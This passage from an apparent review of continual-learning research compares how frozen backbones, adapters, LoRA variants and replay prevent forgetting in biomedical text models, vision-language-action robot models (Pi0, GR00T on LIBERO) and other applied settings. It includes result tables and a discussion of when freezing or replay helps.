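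Two of the methods keep the original weights frozen and train added parts. The adapter method trains new adapters for every dataset and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. OLoRA trains low-rank updates to one shared model and is designed to keep the updates for different tasks in separate directions. The table gives averages over the eight orders. Learning accuracy can be calculated from final accuracy and backward transfer.

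| | Trained weights | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 222 million | 28.5 | −46.1 | 70.0 |
| EWC | 222 million | 48.1 | −26.3 | 71.8 |
| Replay | 222 million | 60.3 | −10.7 | 69.9 |
| GEM | 222 million | 70.9 | −4.3 | 74.7 |
| OLoRA | 2.5 million | 42.1 | −34.4 | 73.1 |
| Adapters | 37.4 million | 72.5 | – | – |
| Joint training | 222 million | 76.1 | – | – |

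OLoRA trained about 1% as many weights as plain fine-tuning and learned each dataset slightly better, but it still lost 34 points on earlier datasets. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B.

The adapters came within 3.6 points of joint training. Zeng and colleagues do not report backward transfer for them, presumably because adapters that never change cannot forget. If so, their final accuracy is also their learning accuracy, and the gap to joint training comes from limited plasticity. That gap is small, given that plain fine-tuning learned each dataset to only about 70% accuracy.

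But separate adapters work only if the system uses the right one for each input. These ten datasets contain visibly different kinds of questions, so a system could tell the datasets apart far more easily than DualPrompt could tell apart random groups of ImageNet-R classes.

Replay did well for a method that kept only five examples per dataset, but it took four to nine times as much computing time as plain fine-tuning. On T5-base, GEM took more than six times as much and joint training only about twice as much, although a hospital that retrained on everything after each new dataset would have to repeat that computation each time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that adapters and similar isolated modules retain the most per hour of computing.

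The adapters' advantage shrank on newer language models. In a shorter test, with one task order and half as many passes over the data, adapters scored 68.43% on T5-base and 59.67% on Qwen-0.6B, which has 600 million weights. Joint training of the Qwen model reached 75.08%. If the adapters forgot nothing, the whole 15-point gap comes from weak learning. Plain fine-tuning, meanwhile, rose from 23.2% to 41.43%, and many methods that train the whole model improved again on a Qwen version with 4 billion weights.

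Zeng and colleagues suggest that adapters become a bottleneck as the backbone grows, but too little training may also be a reason. All methods used the same learning rate and number of passes, and halving the passes had already lowered the adapters' score by 4 points on T5-base with the same task order.

### Robot control: replay did the work

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers build these models from large pretrained image-and-text models, then usually train them on recordings of many robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) uses two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, each with about three billion weights.

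The models learned ten simulated tasks in sequence by copying demonstrations, with 10,000 training steps per task. The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark with several sets of ten tasks. In one set, each task is to put a different grocery item in a basket. During each task, half of the training data came from a memory of earlier tasks, which held a fixed number of recorded moments per task.

The two models differ in what stays frozen. In GR00T, the parts that process images and language were frozen, and only the part that produces movements was trained. In Pi0, the whole image encoder was trained, and the language and movement parts were trained through LoRA.

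The table shows results for the grocery tasks. "Success" is the average success rate in per cent. It must have been measured soon after the model learned each task, since a model that lost 75 points could not finish at 96%. "Loss" is the drop from that level, averaged over all later stages of training, so it is usually smaller than the drop at the end.

| Stored moments per old task | Pi0: success | Loss | GR00T: success | Loss | Small network: success | Loss |
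|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0 | 69.6 | 96.4 | 75.2 | – | – |
| 10 | 87.5 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 75.0 | 63.1 | 53.6 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 4.3 | 96.3 | 11.7 | 62.5 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | 89.7 | −1.1 | 97.5 | 1.9 | 59.5 | 13.2 |

The title's claim, "resistant to forgetting," holds only with replay. Without stored data, both large models, GR00T and Pi0, lost most of what they had learned, and EWC barely helped. With 100 stored moments per task, about 2% of the data, their losses were small except on the most varied set of tasks, where GR00T lost 52.5 points and Pi0 lost 22.9. With 1,000 moments per task, their losses were close to zero, but the small network, which started from random weights, still lost 13 points.

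The top row is the most informative about freezing. GR00T, whose image and language parts were frozen, lost 78% of its initial success on the grocery tasks, and Pi0 lost 76%. On the most varied set, GR00T lost 89% and Pi0 lost 87%. Freezing was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting in GR00T, and Pi0 did not need it once it had replay. This comparison is only indirect because the models also differ in architecture and pretraining. The study did not make the direct comparison, which would train Pi0 with and without a frozen backbone at each memory size.

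One experiment suggests that freezing could still help Pi0 when little replay is available. With ten stored moments per task, the researchers combined the movement part saved after one task with the image and language parts saved after the next, then did the reverse. Using the newer image and language parts hurt performance on the old task more than using the newer movement part. Some of that drop may come from a mismatch, because the movement part had been trained on the older features.

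Pi0 also relearned forgotten tasks quickly. When retrained on the full data for a forgotten task, it regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small network needed 33% to 187%.

Training by reinforcement learning, where a model learns through trial and error instead of copying demonstrations, can remove the need for replay. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) uses it to train vision-language-action models on LIBERO tasks in sequence. With plain sequential training, the models lost 0.3 points on old tasks in one set and 1.0 in another, and gained 2.4 points on old tasks in a third. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens actions the model already tends to take, so it changes the model less than imitation does.

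All of these tasks are simulated and close to the training data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how robust such models remain outside that data, which a forgetting score does not measure.

### Why the cases differ

Three of the studies report final accuracy, so their results fit in one table. For each study, the last column shows the best method that trains the whole backbone and stores old examples.

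| | Frozen, trained parts unprotected | Frozen, trained parts protected | Whole backbone trains, with stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition (PAMAP2) | 76.5 | 84.3 (gates and replay) | 90.1 (DER++) |
| Product reviews | 61.3 | 79.9 (MARS) | 75.5 (DER++) |
| Biomedical text (T5-base) | 42.1 (OLoRA) | 72.5 (adapters) | 70.9 (GEM) |

Protecting the trained parts added between 8 and 30 points. Also keeping the backbone frozen helped only in some cases. The frozen systems did better on both kinds of text, though only narrowly on the biomedical datasets, and worse on the sensor data. The segmentation experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since freezing the old classifiers gained more than three times as much as freezing the backbone.

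Replay explains much of the difference. Freezing helped the activity recogniser when it stored no old recordings, but limited its performance when it could replay them. Pi0 needed no freezing because it also replayed old data. A frozen backbone is therefore most useful where a system cannot keep old data, such as on a watch or in a hospital that is not allowed to share patient records.

Pretraining also matters, but mainly for learning. The robot researchers also trained Pi0's architecture from random weights, with 1,000 stored moments per task. It forgot nothing, but its success rate was 65.5%, against 86.3% for the pretrained model. With less replay, the pretrained versions also forgot less. The sensor backbone had seen only 51 people, yet freezing it lowered learning accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, probably because new people performing familiar activities differ little from the pretraining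 data. Lu and colleagues found that adapting the backbone helped more on image sets far from its pretraining data.

The applied tests are also easier than class-incremental learning in one respect, because the systems don't have to work out which of many similar tasks an input came from. New wearers and new reviews add no new labels, and a robot's instruction states the task, as in "pick up the butter and place it in the basket". Separate modules or a little replay may therefore prevent forgetting more easily here than they would with a growing list of similar classes.
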